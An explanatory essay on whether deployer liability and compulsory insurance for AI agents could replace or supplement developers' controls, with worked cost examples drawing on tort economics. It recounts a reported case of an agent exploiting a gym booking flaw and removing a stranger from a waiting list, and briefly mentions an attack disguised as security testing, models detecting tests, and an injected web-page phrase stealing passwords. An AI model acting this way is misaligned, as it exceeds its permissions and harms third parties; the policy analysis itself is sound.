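# Liability and insurance as alternatives to developer controls over third-party AI agents

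## Agents built on other companies' models, and three ways to limit their harm

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, buying things or running code, with little human supervision. An agent can buy a train ticket, for example, while a chatbot can only tell someone which trains are running. Most businesses that offer agents did not train the model inside them. They pay for access to a model from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and build their own product on top. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expected this kind of market, in which a handful of model companies supply many intermediary firms. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, cites a 2025 survey of 308 senior American executives by the consultancy PwC, in which 79% of companies were already adopting agents.

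When an agent built on another company's model harms somebody, at least two companies are involved. One way to limit the harm is to let the company that made the model decide who may build what with it. Another is to let businesses build what they like, but make them pay for any damage and carry insurance to ensure they can. Businesses could then try new things without a model company's permission, as long as they could pay if something went wrong.

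### From developer to third party

The developer is the company that trains the underlying model and offers access to it. The deployer is the business that builds or runs an agent on a model made by someone else. The deployer writes the agent's standing instructions and connects the model to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service, through software that engineers call scaffolding. It also sets permissions that determine which tools the agent may use and whether the agent has to ask a person first. The user supplies a task, and often the passwords to their own accounts. The third party is a person or firm that the agent harms and that has no contract with the developer or the deployer.

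Real chains are often longer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds the cloud provider that hosts the model. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for agents, counts data selection, model training, later fine-tuning, scaffolding and interface design as separate stages that different firms may carry out. Lawyers call the result the "many hands" problem, in which a victim can show that the agent did the damage but not whose mistake caused it. An agent can also pass part of its work to another company's agent, and the victim may not know that an agent was involved.

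No country treats an AI agent as a legal person, as Li points out, so the agent itself cannot pay for harm, and the law attributes its acts to people and companies. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons draw the same conclusion from a statement on AI harms by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that tries to clarify how English law applies to new technology.

### Controls before the harm, liability after it

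Developer controls are a developer's restrictions on who may use its model and for what: usage rules, identity checks, approval of particular customers or purposes, monitoring, and cutting off access. They act before anything has gone wrong, and they depend on the developer controlling the deployer's access to the model. The developer loses that control once it publishes the model for anyone to download.

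Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court orders someone to compensate the victim. The threat of that order influences behaviour only to the extent that people anticipate it. A deployer that expects to pay $200,000 for an incident has a reason to spend money on preventing one. The relevant branch of law is tort, which lets an injured person claim compensation from someone with whom they have no contract. Third parties need tort law because, unlike customers, they cannot demand safeguards before signing a contract or take their business elsewhere.

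The law has several rules for deciding when a defendant must pay, and Interface illustrates them with everyday cases:

- Under negligence, a defendant is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. A café owner who leaves a cellar hatch open while restocking is liable to the customer who falls in, because a sensible owner would have foreseen the fall and closed the hatch.
- Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it caused, however careful it was. The owner of a chemical plant may have followed every safety standard and must still compensate the villagers whom a leak has injured.
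- Product liability makes producers pay for harm caused by defective products, such as a portable charger that catches fire in normal use. It sounds strict, but Weil and colleagues note that in American law the usual test for a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which brings back much of the negligence inquiry.

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters more for agents than for physical hazards such as cellar hatches. An agent's steps toward its goal are not programmed in advance, so a victim may struggle to prove that any particular precaution would have prevented the harm. Strict liability removes the need for that proof, but it makes careful deployers pay as well as careless ones. The rule a court would apply to an agent today varies by country and is partly unsettled.

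### What insurance adds, with numbers

Insurance turns an uncertain later payment into a certain earlier one. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 businesses each run a booking agent, and each has a 1% chance per year of an incident for which a court would award $200,000. The average cost is $2,000 per business per year. Without insurance, about ten businesses pay $200,000 each in a typical year, which could close a small firm, and the rest pay nothing.

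An insurer offers to take on this risk for a premium, a fixed yearly price, of $2,500. The policy has a deductible of $10,000, which is the part of a loss that the business still pays itself, and a policy limit of $1 million, which is the most the insurer will pay. On a $200,000 award, then, the business pays $10,000 and the insurer $190,000. On a $3 million award the insurer stops at $1 million and the business owes the other $2 million, if it has it. Across all 1,000 policies the insurer collects $2.5 million and expects to pay out $1.9 million, which leaves $600,000 for staff, profit and bad years. (This assumes that incidents strike more or less independently. Businesses that share a model may not be so lucky, and Weil and colleagues warn that one model's failure could hit many applications at once.)

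Now suppose that a business could halve its risk, from 1% to 0.5%, by spending $600 a year on having an employee check the agent's riskier actions. Without insurance, the check saves the business $1,000 a year in expected damages, so the $600 is well spent. With the policy, the check saves it only $50 a year, half a percent of its $10,000 deductible, so the business will probably skip it. Economists call this moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. The insurer can restore the incentive by discounting the premium, but only if it can tell which businesses do the checks. Its expected payments to a careful business fall by $950 a year, and if it takes that much off the premium, the business again saves $1,000 for its $600.

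Moral hazard can also arise without an insurer. Interface warns that if the law excused users whose agents were too autonomous to control, people might carelessly hand tasks to the most autonomous agents, trusting that somebody else would pay.

Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the most eager to buy insurance. Suppose half of the 1,000 businesses are careful, with a 0.5% risk, and half are careless, with a 1.5% risk, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. The average risk is still 1%, so the premium is still $2,500. The insurer expects to pay out only $950 on a careful business's policy, so some careful businesses will go without cover. It expects to pay out $2,850 on a careless business's policy, which makes the premium a bargain for that business. If every careful business leaves, the insurer loses $350 a policy before paying its own staff, and has to raise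 the premium to about $3,450.

Compulsory insurance keeps careful businesses in the pool, though they subsidise careless ones until the insurer can tell them apart. Its more familiar purpose is to ensure that victims are compensated. American states require drivers to carry a minimum of cover for injuries to other people, and Weil and colleagues want a comparable mandate for both developers and deployers in certain uses of AI. A mandate for developers would work quite differently from one for deployers, because it would cover a few very large companies rather than many mostly smaller ones.

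### The fitness class in Melbourne

A small incident in Australia illustrates these roles. On 10 August 2026 ABC News, the country's public broadcaster, reported that a man's AI assistant had exploited a gym's booking system. The man, Andrew Bird of Melbourne, wanted places in an often overbooked pilates class, according to Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which republished a BBC report. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* is probably the fullest account in English outside the ABC's own. Bird was using OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a person's apps and accounts, reportedly with a model from Anthropic's Claude service. The agent allegedly found a security flaw in the booking software and used it to reserve classes months ahead, past the system's normal limit. Bird then asked whether it could also move him up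 a waiting list. It removed the customer at the head of the queue and told Bird he had moved from fourth place to third. When he asked it to put the customer back, it said it could not. He later had the agent write to the software company about the flaw.

Much of this account rests on what Bird told the ABC and wrote on his blog, along with messages from the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, a point that sceptical readers on Reddit emphasised. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, published a notice the next day (ASD, 2026), but it relies on the ABC report and mentions no inquiry of its own. Accounts also differ on the details. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that the agent booked several weeks too far ahead, while others report months. Axios' article on liability reports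 that the stranger lost a place in the class itself, while ASD, Information Age and Axios' earlier *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) report that it was a place on the waiting list, which is likelier. Still, the story is easy to believe, since within a few weeks of it Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each reported models of their own hacking outside systems during testing.

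Several parties could have prevented it:

| Party | Part in the incident | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (reportedly Anthropic) | Supplied the model | Train the model to refuse to exploit security flaws; monitor for such use and stop it |
| OpenClaw project | Supplied the software linking the model to tools | Make approval the default before the agent changes anything on other people's systems |
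| Bird, in the deployer's role | Set up the agent and gave it access | Restrict what it could do without asking |
| Bird, as user | Set the task | Rule out any step that affected other customers |
| Booking-software company | Sold software with a flaw | Find and close the flaw |
| Gym | Chose the software | Ask for evidence of security testing |

The displaced customer could have done nothing.

People who commented on the case emphasised different problems. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that any similar software could have produced the same result and that the newest models from the top developers usually refuse such behaviour. His explanation shifts attention from OpenClaw to the model, and he is not a neutral source. Niusha Shafiabady, who heads information technology at Australian Catholic University, faulted OpenClaw for giving a model tools and access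 without strong guardrails, but thought the fragile booking system was the more serious danger. ASD advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and approve their actions, and software makers to scan their products for flaws.

Bird filled two roles at once because he ran the agent himself, so a law requiring businesses to insure the agents they deploy would have missed him. It would cover a start-up that sold the same assistant by subscription to ten thousand gym-goers. Deployer liability is most useful in that arrangement, because there is a company to sue, perhaps one with assets. The developer's gatekeeping would not have done much better against Bird. He was an ordinary customer with a harmless purpose, and an identity check or an approval process would presumably have let him through. Monitoring might have caught the agent in the act. The model might also have refused, although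 that depends on how the developer trains it, not on whom the developer lets in.

The damage was also too small to sue over, since it only concerned a place on a pilates waiting list. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore have given Bird, or the imagined start-up, little reason to be careful. The same behaviour in a queue for surgery would be serious enough to justify a lawsuit.

### Replace, supplement or neither

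Should deployer liability with compulsory insurance replace developer controls, supplement them, or neither? If it replaced them, a developer would sell access to any business with proof of insurance and would stop vetting what its customers build. The start-up with the booking assistant would answer to its insurer and, if something went wrong, to a court. If it supplemented them, the start-up would need insurance and would also have to follow the developer's rules, and the developer could still cut it off. "Neither" would be the right answer if liability and insurance added cost without making agents safer, for instance because deployers went bankrupt before paying or insurers could not tell careful deployers from careless ones. Prevention would then fall to developers or public regulators. The answer may also depend on the kind of harm, since a system that handles lost bookings well could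 fail badly when an agent shuts down a hospital's network.

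## Controlling access beforehand or imposing liability afterwards

The argument for replacing developer controls with liability and insurance has five premises:

1. Deployers can prevent most of the harm. They choose an agent's tools and permissions and decide when it has to ask a person.
2. Liability will reach them. Victims will notice the harm, find out which business was behind the agent, and win in court often enough for the threat to matter.
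3. Insurance will make them able to pay, even when the damages exceed everything the business owns.
4. Insurers will make them careful, by charging careless deployers more or refusing to cover them.
5. Developer controls are coarse and costly. They turn away harmless businesses, miss dangerous ones and hold back useful products.

The premises about deployers and insurers depend on one another. A business that could easily prevent a harm has little reason to do so if nobody ever sues it, and a lawsuit against a bankrupt start-up compensates no one. The argument also needs the premise about developer controls, because if controls had no drawbacks and occasionally helped, there would be no reason to give them up, however well liability worked. The following sections test each premise in turn, starting with developer controls because liability and insurance have to work better than those controls.

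### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued that the choice between letting victims sue and regulating safety directly depends on four conditions: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might never be sued, and what each system costs to administer. He concluded that liability mostly suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct rules. If an AI agent double-books a restaurant table, that is clearly an ordinary accident, but an agent that can open valves at a chemical plant is closer to the hazards that governments regulate.

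Shavell was writing about public regulators, and a developer is a private company. A developer can read its customers' traffic, which few safety inspectors can do. Unlike a regulator's rules, which bind a whole industry, its rules bind only the businesses that buy from it. It can also close an account under a contract it wrote, usually without the hearings and appeals that people expect from a public agency. And it may put its own revenue and reputation first, whereas a regulator is supposed to count everybody's gains and losses.

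### Who knows more about the risk

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the party that would have to pay for the harm, so it works best when that party understands the risk. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm that occurred, while a regulator or developer writing rules in advance has to estimate what each precaution costs, how much it helps and how valuable the activity is.

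For most agents, the deployer has better information than the developer. A company that sells a booking agent to clinics knows whether the agent can cancel appointments or only suggest cancelling them, and whether a receptionist approves each change. The developer sees less, though more than people often assume. When an agent uses a tool, the deployer's software sends the model a description of the tool, the model replies with a proposed action, and the software sends back the result. If the deployer buys access directly from the developer, all of this passes through the developer's servers as text. Google's 2025 documentation allowed it to keep such text from its Gemini developer service for 55 days to look for abuse. OpenAI kept the equivalent text for up to 30 days, with exceptions for some approved customers.

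If the text contains a request to cancel appointment 4471, the developer cannot tell from it whether the receptionist still has to approve the cancellation, whether the login belongs to a real clinic or a test system, or whether the patient asked for it. The developer also does not see steps that the deployer hands to another company's model or to ordinary software. If a patient later arrives for an appointment that no longer exists, the developer does not find out unless somebody complains.

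Developers know more than deployers about the model itself, and they can compare traffic across customers. This can help them detect misuse. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking pieces and told the model that they were doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days and closed accounts as it identified them. No single victim could have seen the pattern across the attacks. However, a few of the break-ins had already succeeded, and the attackers were using Anthropic's own product, which probably gave the company a better view than it has of most deployers' agents.

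Developers also have to judge some risks before release, and this has become harder. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) deals with businesses that modify a model rather than only build on it. Many developers say they monitor such businesses, but the paper argues that even developers who do not release their models for download are unlikely to anticipate every risky modification.

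A business that deploys an agent knows more than the developer about harms that depend on how it set the agent up, which favors liability for those harms. The developer knows more about flaws that every copy of the model shares and about abuse that shows up only across many requests, which favors developer controls.

### Deployers that cannot pay or never face a suit

A start-up with $50,000 in the bank loses no more from a $5 million judgment than from a $50,000 one, so liability alone gives it too little reason to prevent the larger harm. Compulsory insurance is one response. Developer controls do not have this particular weakness, because a developer can close a deployer's account regardless of how much money the deployer has.

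The chance that whoever is responsible will escape a lawsuit is a bigger problem for agents than for most machines. Someone hit by a delivery van knows it happened and can usually read the name on the side. The customer the Melbourne agent removed from a waiting list may have noticed only that the class was still full. Losses too small to sue over, such as that one, can still add up. If a faulty shopping agent costs 40,000 strangers $5 each, the total is $200,000, the same as a single award in the earlier booking example, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $5. A group lawsuit might work if someone could find the victims and prove what happened. The developer might see the same suspicious action thousands of times in its logs and suspend the account.

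Developers can also make it harder for deployers to hide. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would no longer serve companies majority-owned from countries where it does not offer its models, such as China. An identity check gives a victim somebody to sue, at least if the developer keeps the record and a court can order the developer to hand it over. The check cannot determine whether an agent is well designed.

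Identity checks therefore help liability more than they compete with it. Abolishing developer controls entirely would require another way to link each agent to a business with a known name and address. Insurers might make this link, because they have to know whom they are covering, but uninsured deployers would be the most likely to stay anonymous.

### What each system costs to run

Courts do little until someone is hurt, so liability is cheap when accidents are rare, even though each lawsuit is expensive. Controls impose a cost on every deployer, including the great majority that would never have harmed anyone.

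The bigger drawback of screening is probably mistaken refusals. Suppose that 100,000 businesses want to build on a model, that 100 of them are dangerous, and that the developer's screening catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly refuses 1% of the others. It would stop 90 dangerous businesses and 999 harmless ones, or about 11 harmless businesses for every dangerous one. Even if screening were free, it would be worthwhile only if the average dangerous business did more than 11 times as much damage as the average harmless one did good. This seems unlikely for agents that book restaurant tables, but quite plausible for agents that write software for breaking into computers.

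How many mistakes a developer makes depends on the kind of control:

| Control | Example | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review consumer-facing output in fields such as law, medicine and finance | Applies to careful and careless businesses alike; hard to check from the traffic |
| Identity checks | OpenAI's document check for advanced models | Cheap, but reveals nothing about the agent's design |
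| Approval for sensitive uses | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, begun in February 2026, gives verified security workers fuller help with tasks that could also aid attackers | Can fit the customer closely, but takes effort for each one |
| Monitoring | Google's review of Gemini traffic for abuse | Misses harm that looks like normal work |
| Suspension | Anthropic's closure of the attackers' accounts | Fast, but stops a deployer's harmless work too |

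Google's policy on prohibited uses has a rule similar to Anthropic's, barring automated decisions that seriously affect people's rights in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing unless a human supervises them. Such rules are sensible as general advice, but they are coarse because they sort businesses by subject. A company that sends reminders about dental appointments may have to prove that it does not provide medical care.

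Individual approval is more precise, and developers have used it for their most dangerous products. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model off general sale because of its hacking abilities and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. Developers can feasibly vet dozens of large organisations this way, but it would be unreasonable to vet every small firm with a booking assistant.

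One decision by a developer can nevertheless cover thousands of agents, an economy of scale that courts lack. Suppose someone discovers that a certain phrase hidden in a web page makes agents built on a particular model email their users' passwords to a stranger. The developer can add a filter and protect all its direct customers within days. Without the filter, each deployer would have to learn of the trick and block it separately, while victims of the slower deployers started lawsuits that might take years.

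The filter also acts before anyone's password is stolen. When the threat of a lawsuit fails to make a deployer careful, liability can offer the victim only money. That may be enough for a lost booking, but it is a poor remedy for a death or the exposure of somebody's medical history. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A lawsuit after an attack with such a weapon would come too late, and liability has particular trouble with harms that large.

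### Whether a refusal stops anyone

A developer can know about a danger and still fail to prevent it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, studied private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. An accountant who will not approve false accounts is a typical example, since the company needs a signature before it can sell its shares. Kraakman wanted to know when the law should hold such people liable for failing to refuse, and the answer again involves four conditions:

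- Practical penalties on the wrongdoers themselves do not deter enough of them.
- The gatekeepers do not already have sufficient reasons of their own to step in.
- The gatekeepers can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- The law can get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Developers today mostly act as gatekeepers by choice. Bengio and colleagues note that most measures for managing AI risk are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law. Kraakman's conditions are still useful, because a customer who can easily get around a refusal can do so whether the refusal is voluntary or legally required.

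Whether the condition about penalties is met depends on the deployer. An established software company with assets and a reputation will respond to the threat of a lawsuit, so there is less need for a gatekeeper, but an anonymous fraudster will not respond to it. The condition about cost is easier to meet for identity checks and automatic filters than for a thorough review of each agent's design. The condition about alternatives is the hardest to meet.

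Some deployers buy access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which resell other companies' models on their cloud platforms and usually handle the customer's account. Amazon has told customers of Bedrock, its model service, that the companies whose models it offers cannot see their prompts. The developer's usage rules may still apply by contract, but the developer would have to rely on someone else to notice a breach. A deployer that the developer has refused might also buy through a smaller reseller that asks fewer questions, or set up a new company to buy access. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* raises the related possibility that a developer could create a separate subsidiary to modify a model and so avoid duties that would fall on the parent.

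Other deployers switch to a rival developer. A restaurant-booking agent does not need the best model, and several companies sell models that are good enough. Unless all developers apply the same rules and share the names of businesses they have refused, the strictest developer mainly loses customers to the others.

Downloadable models do the most to weaken a developer's refusal of access, since nobody can revoke a copy already on a deployer's computer. The company that published the model cannot monitor the copy either, and a skilled user can remove much of its safety training. By late 2026 the best downloadable models were only months behind the best closed ones. A refusal therefore has almost no lasting effect on an ordinary agent, because last year's abilities are enough for tasks such as booking a table. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, but deployers who do not want to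 buy it can rent downloadable models from hosting companies.

Refusing access can increase harm if deployers switch to a riskier model. Suppose a developer turns away 100 deployers whose agents would each have had a 1% chance of an incident per year, or one expected incident in total. If 60 of them move to a model with weaker safeguards and a 2% chance, they will cause an average of 1.2 incidents a year, 0.2 more than if the developer had accepted all 100. In general, refusal increases harm when the share of deployers who switch, multiplied by the ratio of the new model's risk to the old model's, exceeds one. Nobody seems to have measured either number for AI agents.

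Liability is much better in this respect. A deployer is as liable for an agent built on a downloaded model as for one built on Claude or Gemini, so it cannot escape liability by changing suppliers. (It can still escape by hiding or going bankrupt.) This may be the best argument for putting the main burden on deployers, and it gets stronger as downloadable models improve.

A delay of a few months is still useful when an ability is new and dangerous. If only one company's model can find serious security flaws in common software, restricting access gives defenders time to repair them before attackers have an equivalent model. The Mythos programme was an attempt to use that time. The benefit depends on whether defenders finish the repairs, and it does not apply to agents whose abilities are already widely available.

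### A gatekeeper with a business to run

Even where a refusal would be effective, the developer may not want to refuse. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) describes problems with relying on lawyers, investment banks and accountants to restrain their corporate clients. These gatekeepers depend on their clients for income, and they may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing. When several of them work on the same transaction, each may leave a problem to the others. A developer has the same conflict of interest when its largest customer is also its riskiest. With AI agents, the cloud company and the maker of the scaffolding software might each assume that the developer is watching.

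Liability rules can discourage companies from monitoring how customers use their AI. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020) examined how the European rules of the time applied to companies that rent out AI models. Those rules protected passive hosts from liability for illegal material that they did not know about. If AI providers qualified for that protection, monitoring their customers could have made them lose it or obliged them to act on whatever they found, so they might have preferred to "play dumb". The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 reduced the problem, because providers no longer lose the protection merely for monitoring voluntarily and in good faith. The incentive may remain elsewhere, in any legal system where a company faces more liability if it saw a warning than if it never looked.

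Developers can also refuse agents they should approve. A developer that approves a useful medical agent earns a small fee per use, while patients get most of the benefit. If the agent kills someone, the developer's name will be in the headlines. Refusing is therefore safer for the company, even when approval would be better for patients. Banks have reacted similarly to laws that require them to watch for money laundering. Some have stopped serving whole Caribbean countries rather than sort honest customers from dishonest ones, and people there have lost access to ordinary banking. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* warns that if the law made developers responsible for what their customers do to a model, some might forbid even useful modifications.

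Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell their own agents, so a rule that keeps out an unsafe coding agent may also keep out a rival. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) analyse this mixture of safety and competitive motives where an online platform decides whether its users may send an AI agent into their accounts. The platform is something like a shop or a social network rather than the model's developer, but the economics are similar. In their economic model, a user, an agent company and a platform must each invest before knowing how the gains will be divided.

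If the platform can shut agents out whenever it likes, the agent company has reason to invest less. It might spend $500,000 adapting its product to the platform, only for the platform to demand most of the profit to let it stay. Economists call this hold-up. If users may send in any agent they like, the threat disappears, but the agent company spends too little on safety because some of the harm falls on other people. Zhang and Xu propose a middle course, in which an agent that meets verifiable requirements has a right to enter and the platform can refuse the rest. The requirements include the user's authorisation, records that an auditor can check and limits on the data the agent collects. In their simulations this arrangement wastes less than either extreme, though they used illustrative numbers, not estimates from a real dispute.

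Deployers are probably less vulnerable to hold-up by a model developer, since they can change models more easily than a user can change banks. Still, a start-up may have spent a year adjusting its product to one model's behavior, and would have to redo much of that work if it switched. The proposal could be adapted to require a developer to accept any deployer that had insurance and had passed an audit, while letting it suspend one that broke specific rules. Deployers could then invest without fear of an arbitrary refusal, and the developer could still act in an emergency.

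Some writers doubt that providers should make such decisions at all. *Out of Context* (2023), a study of fairness in rented AI services, suggests that a provider could limit a service to the regions or industries that suit it best. It also asks whether a private provider should decide which uses are ethical and who deserves access, and leaves the question open. The answer may depend on the use. Few people would object if a developer blocked a tool for stealing passwords, but a developer that decides which political campaigns may use an agent exercises a kind of power that voters normally give to legislators.

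Outside supervision could limit that power. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers who join a private governance scheme from tort claims over what users do with their models. They would remain liable under statutes, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws, and for harm from their own internal use of a model. The proposal addresses only developers' liability, but it would also affect deployers, because victims who could no longer sue the developer over misuse would have to seek compensation from the business that deployed the agent or from its insurer. In a milder version of the proposal, developers would receive only a legal presumption in their favour, which a victim could rebut.

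### Why using both can be better than using either

Controls and liability can be used together. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows mathematically how each can offset the other's weaknesses. Regulators in the model do not know enough about individual businesses to give each one the right rule. Liability leaves the decision to the business but gives it too little incentive to prevent harm, because some victims do not sue and some businesses cannot pay. Either method can therefore be better than the other, but combining them is generally better than using either alone.

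A made-up example shows why. One business has a restaurant-booking agent and another has a clinic-booking agent. An incident with the restaurant agent costs outsiders $200,000, and one with the clinic agent costs them $1 million. If a business does nothing, it has a 1% chance of an incident per year. It can spend $600 on checking the agent's riskier actions, which cuts the chance to 0.5%, or it can instead spend $2,500 on having a person approve every action, which cuts it to 0.1%.

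The best precaution is the one with the lowest sum of cost and expected harm. For the restaurant agent, this is the $600 check, which totals $1,600 ($600 plus 0.5% of $200,000). For the clinic agent, it is approval of every action, which totals $3,500 ($2,500 plus 0.1% of $1 million).

Now suppose only half of all victims sue, and those who sue recover everything. The restaurant business expects to pay $1,000 a year in damages if it does nothing. With the check, it would pay $500 in damages plus $600 for the check itself, or $1,100 in total, so it does nothing. The clinic business still chooses to approve every action, because that costs $3,000 in total, compared with $3,100 if it uses the cheaper check. A developer could impose a rule instead, but suppose it cannot tell the two businesses apart and has to apply the same rule to both.

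| Arrangement | Restaurant agent, total cost | Clinic agent, total cost | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | $2,000 | $3,500 | $5,500 |
| Rule only: check riskier actions | $1,600 | $5,600 | $7,200 |
| Rule only: approve every action | $2,700 | $3,500 | $6,200 |
| Check riskier actions, plus liability | $1,600 | $3,500 | $5,100 |

Liability alone works better here than either rule alone, and combining liability with a rule works better still. The rule makes the restaurant business take the precaution it would otherwise skip, and liability makes the clinic business do more than the rule requires. The rule can also be milder than the best rule would be without liability, which helps deployers who find developer controls burdensome.

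The result depends on how many victims sue. If fewer than 47.5% do, the clinic business will save money by doing only the cheaper check, and the combination will cost $7,200, which is more than requiring approval for every action. If 60% or more sue, the restaurant business would do the check without being told, so the rule would add nothing. Controls therefore need to be stricter when liability is weak and can be relaxed when it is strong.

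The example also assumes that somebody can enforce the rule. A developer that sees only the model's traffic may not know whether a receptionist reviews each action or just clicks "yes" all day. It can still verify a deployer's identity, block a known attack and suspend an account that shows a pattern of abuse. But enforcing rules about what happens inside the deployer's business requires an inspector who can go and look, who might be a public regulator, an auditor or an insurer.

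## Which party can prevent the harm most cheaply

The case for making deployers pay assumes that they can prevent most of the harm. In the economics of accidents, the "cheapest cost avoider" is the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. The idea comes from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) by the law professor Guido Calabresi, who thought that accident law, besides doing justice, should keep the total cost of accidents as low as possible. According to a survey of the field on FindLaw, that total includes the harm, the precautions taken by both sides, insurance and the administration of the system.

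### The Hand test and the cheapest cost avoider

The best-known economic test of negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. In symbols, this is B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss.

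Economists usually apply the test by comparing the cost of each additional precaution with the additional harm it prevents, as Grady sets out in *A New Positive Economic Theory of Negligence* (1983). For the restaurant-booking agent in the earlier example, checking riskier actions costs $600 and prevents $1,000 of expected harm, so a business that skips the check is negligent. Having a person approve every action costs another $1,900 but prevents only another $800, so the business does not have to do it. For the clinic agent, whose incidents cost $1 million, human approval also costs another $1,900 but prevents another $4,000 of expected harm, so a business that only checked riskier actions would be negligent.

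A court can do this arithmetic only if it knows the numbers. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed that the court decide only which party was best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. That party would pay for the harm even if it had been careful, and nobody would have to prove that the $600 check was worthwhile. This test might work well for AI agents, since few judges know what a good approval system costs or how many incidents it prevents.

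Calabresi defines the cheapest cost avoider through a thought experiment. Suppose the law made an arbitrary person bear the cost of every accident, and that person could pay others to change their behaviour. The cheapest cost avoider is whoever it would be most worthwhile to pay. If this person had to cover all the damage done by booking agents, they might pay the developer to retrain the model, or pay the start-ups that sell the agents to restrict what the agents can do. They would start with the payment that reduced total cost the most.

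The Hand test can miss the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply because a court applies it to one party at a time. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine a $100 accident that the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. Under the traditional rule, a victim who failed to take a worthwhile precaution got nothing. An injurer who knew this could skip the $5 precaution and expect the victim to spend $50, so preventing the accident would cost $45 more than necessary.

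Calabresi and Hirschoff also recognised that the party best placed to judge a risk may not be the one best placed to act on it. A court then has to weigh the two advantages. This happens often with agents. A developer may understand why its model obeys instructions planted in an email, but only the deployer can remove the agent's access to the inbox.

### What each party can do, and at what cost

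Companies rarely publish what their precautions cost, so the comparison here is rough.

| Precaution | Who can take it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse harmful steps | Developer | Expensive once, then almost free for each extra deployment; the model may also refuse harmless work |
| Resist malicious instructions in web pages and emails | Developer, through training and filters; deployer, by limiting what the agent reads and what it can do afterwards | High and continuing for the developer; modest for each deployer |
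| Restrict permissions | Deployer, with switches that the scaffolding software has to provide | Minutes to set, but the agent becomes less useful |
| Limit spending | Deployer or user | Very little, apart from an occasional blocked purchase |
| Require human approval | Deployer builds the prompt; an employee or user answers it | Cheap to build, expensive in staff time |
| Keep logs | Deployer for actions and approvals; developer for the model's traffic | Storage and privacy; prevents little without someone to read them |
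| Choose a safer task | User; deployer, by narrowing what the product offers | Whatever the riskier task would have been worth |

Most of the developer's precautions have a high fixed cost that many customers can share. Calabresi and Hirschoff make the same point about ordinary safety devices, noting that a $100 device that prevents ten equal accidents costs $10 per accident avoided. Deployers have to repeat their precautions for every agent, but they can tailor those precautions to the agent's job.

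Some of these precautions work less well than they sound. In *Acting with AI*, a proposal for dividing responsibility when agents cause harm, Yao (2026) calls checks on a running agent costly and imperfect and warns that people may stop reading approval prompts as they get used to them. An employee who approves 200 prompts a day without reading them prevents almost no harm, at almost the same cost as reviewing them properly.

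Yao also notes that when a developer sells its own agent, it builds many of the deployer's precautions too. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can ask for permission before they run commands or use the network. These prompts respond to technical risk, but an agent can also sign its owner up for an expensive contract by sending an email, which needs no unusual access to the computer.

### A $10 million example

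Suppose a thousand deployments of agents built on one model cause $10 million of expected harm a year. The developer could spend $1 million on a fix that halves the harm. The deployers could each spend $1,000 on limits, $1 million in total, that would cut the harm by 60%. If the developer and the deployers both act, the limits remove 60% of the $5 million that remains after the fix.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
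|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Developer's fix | $1 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| Deployers' limits | $1 million | $4 million | $5 million |
| Both | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |

A court looking for a single cheapest cost avoider would choose the deployers, because they prevent $6 million of harm for the same money the developer would spend to prevent $5 million. If the developer then escapes all liability and has no other reason to act, the total cost is $5 million. If the court wrongly chooses the developer, the total cost is $6 million. The court can reduce it to $4 million only by giving both parties a reason to act.

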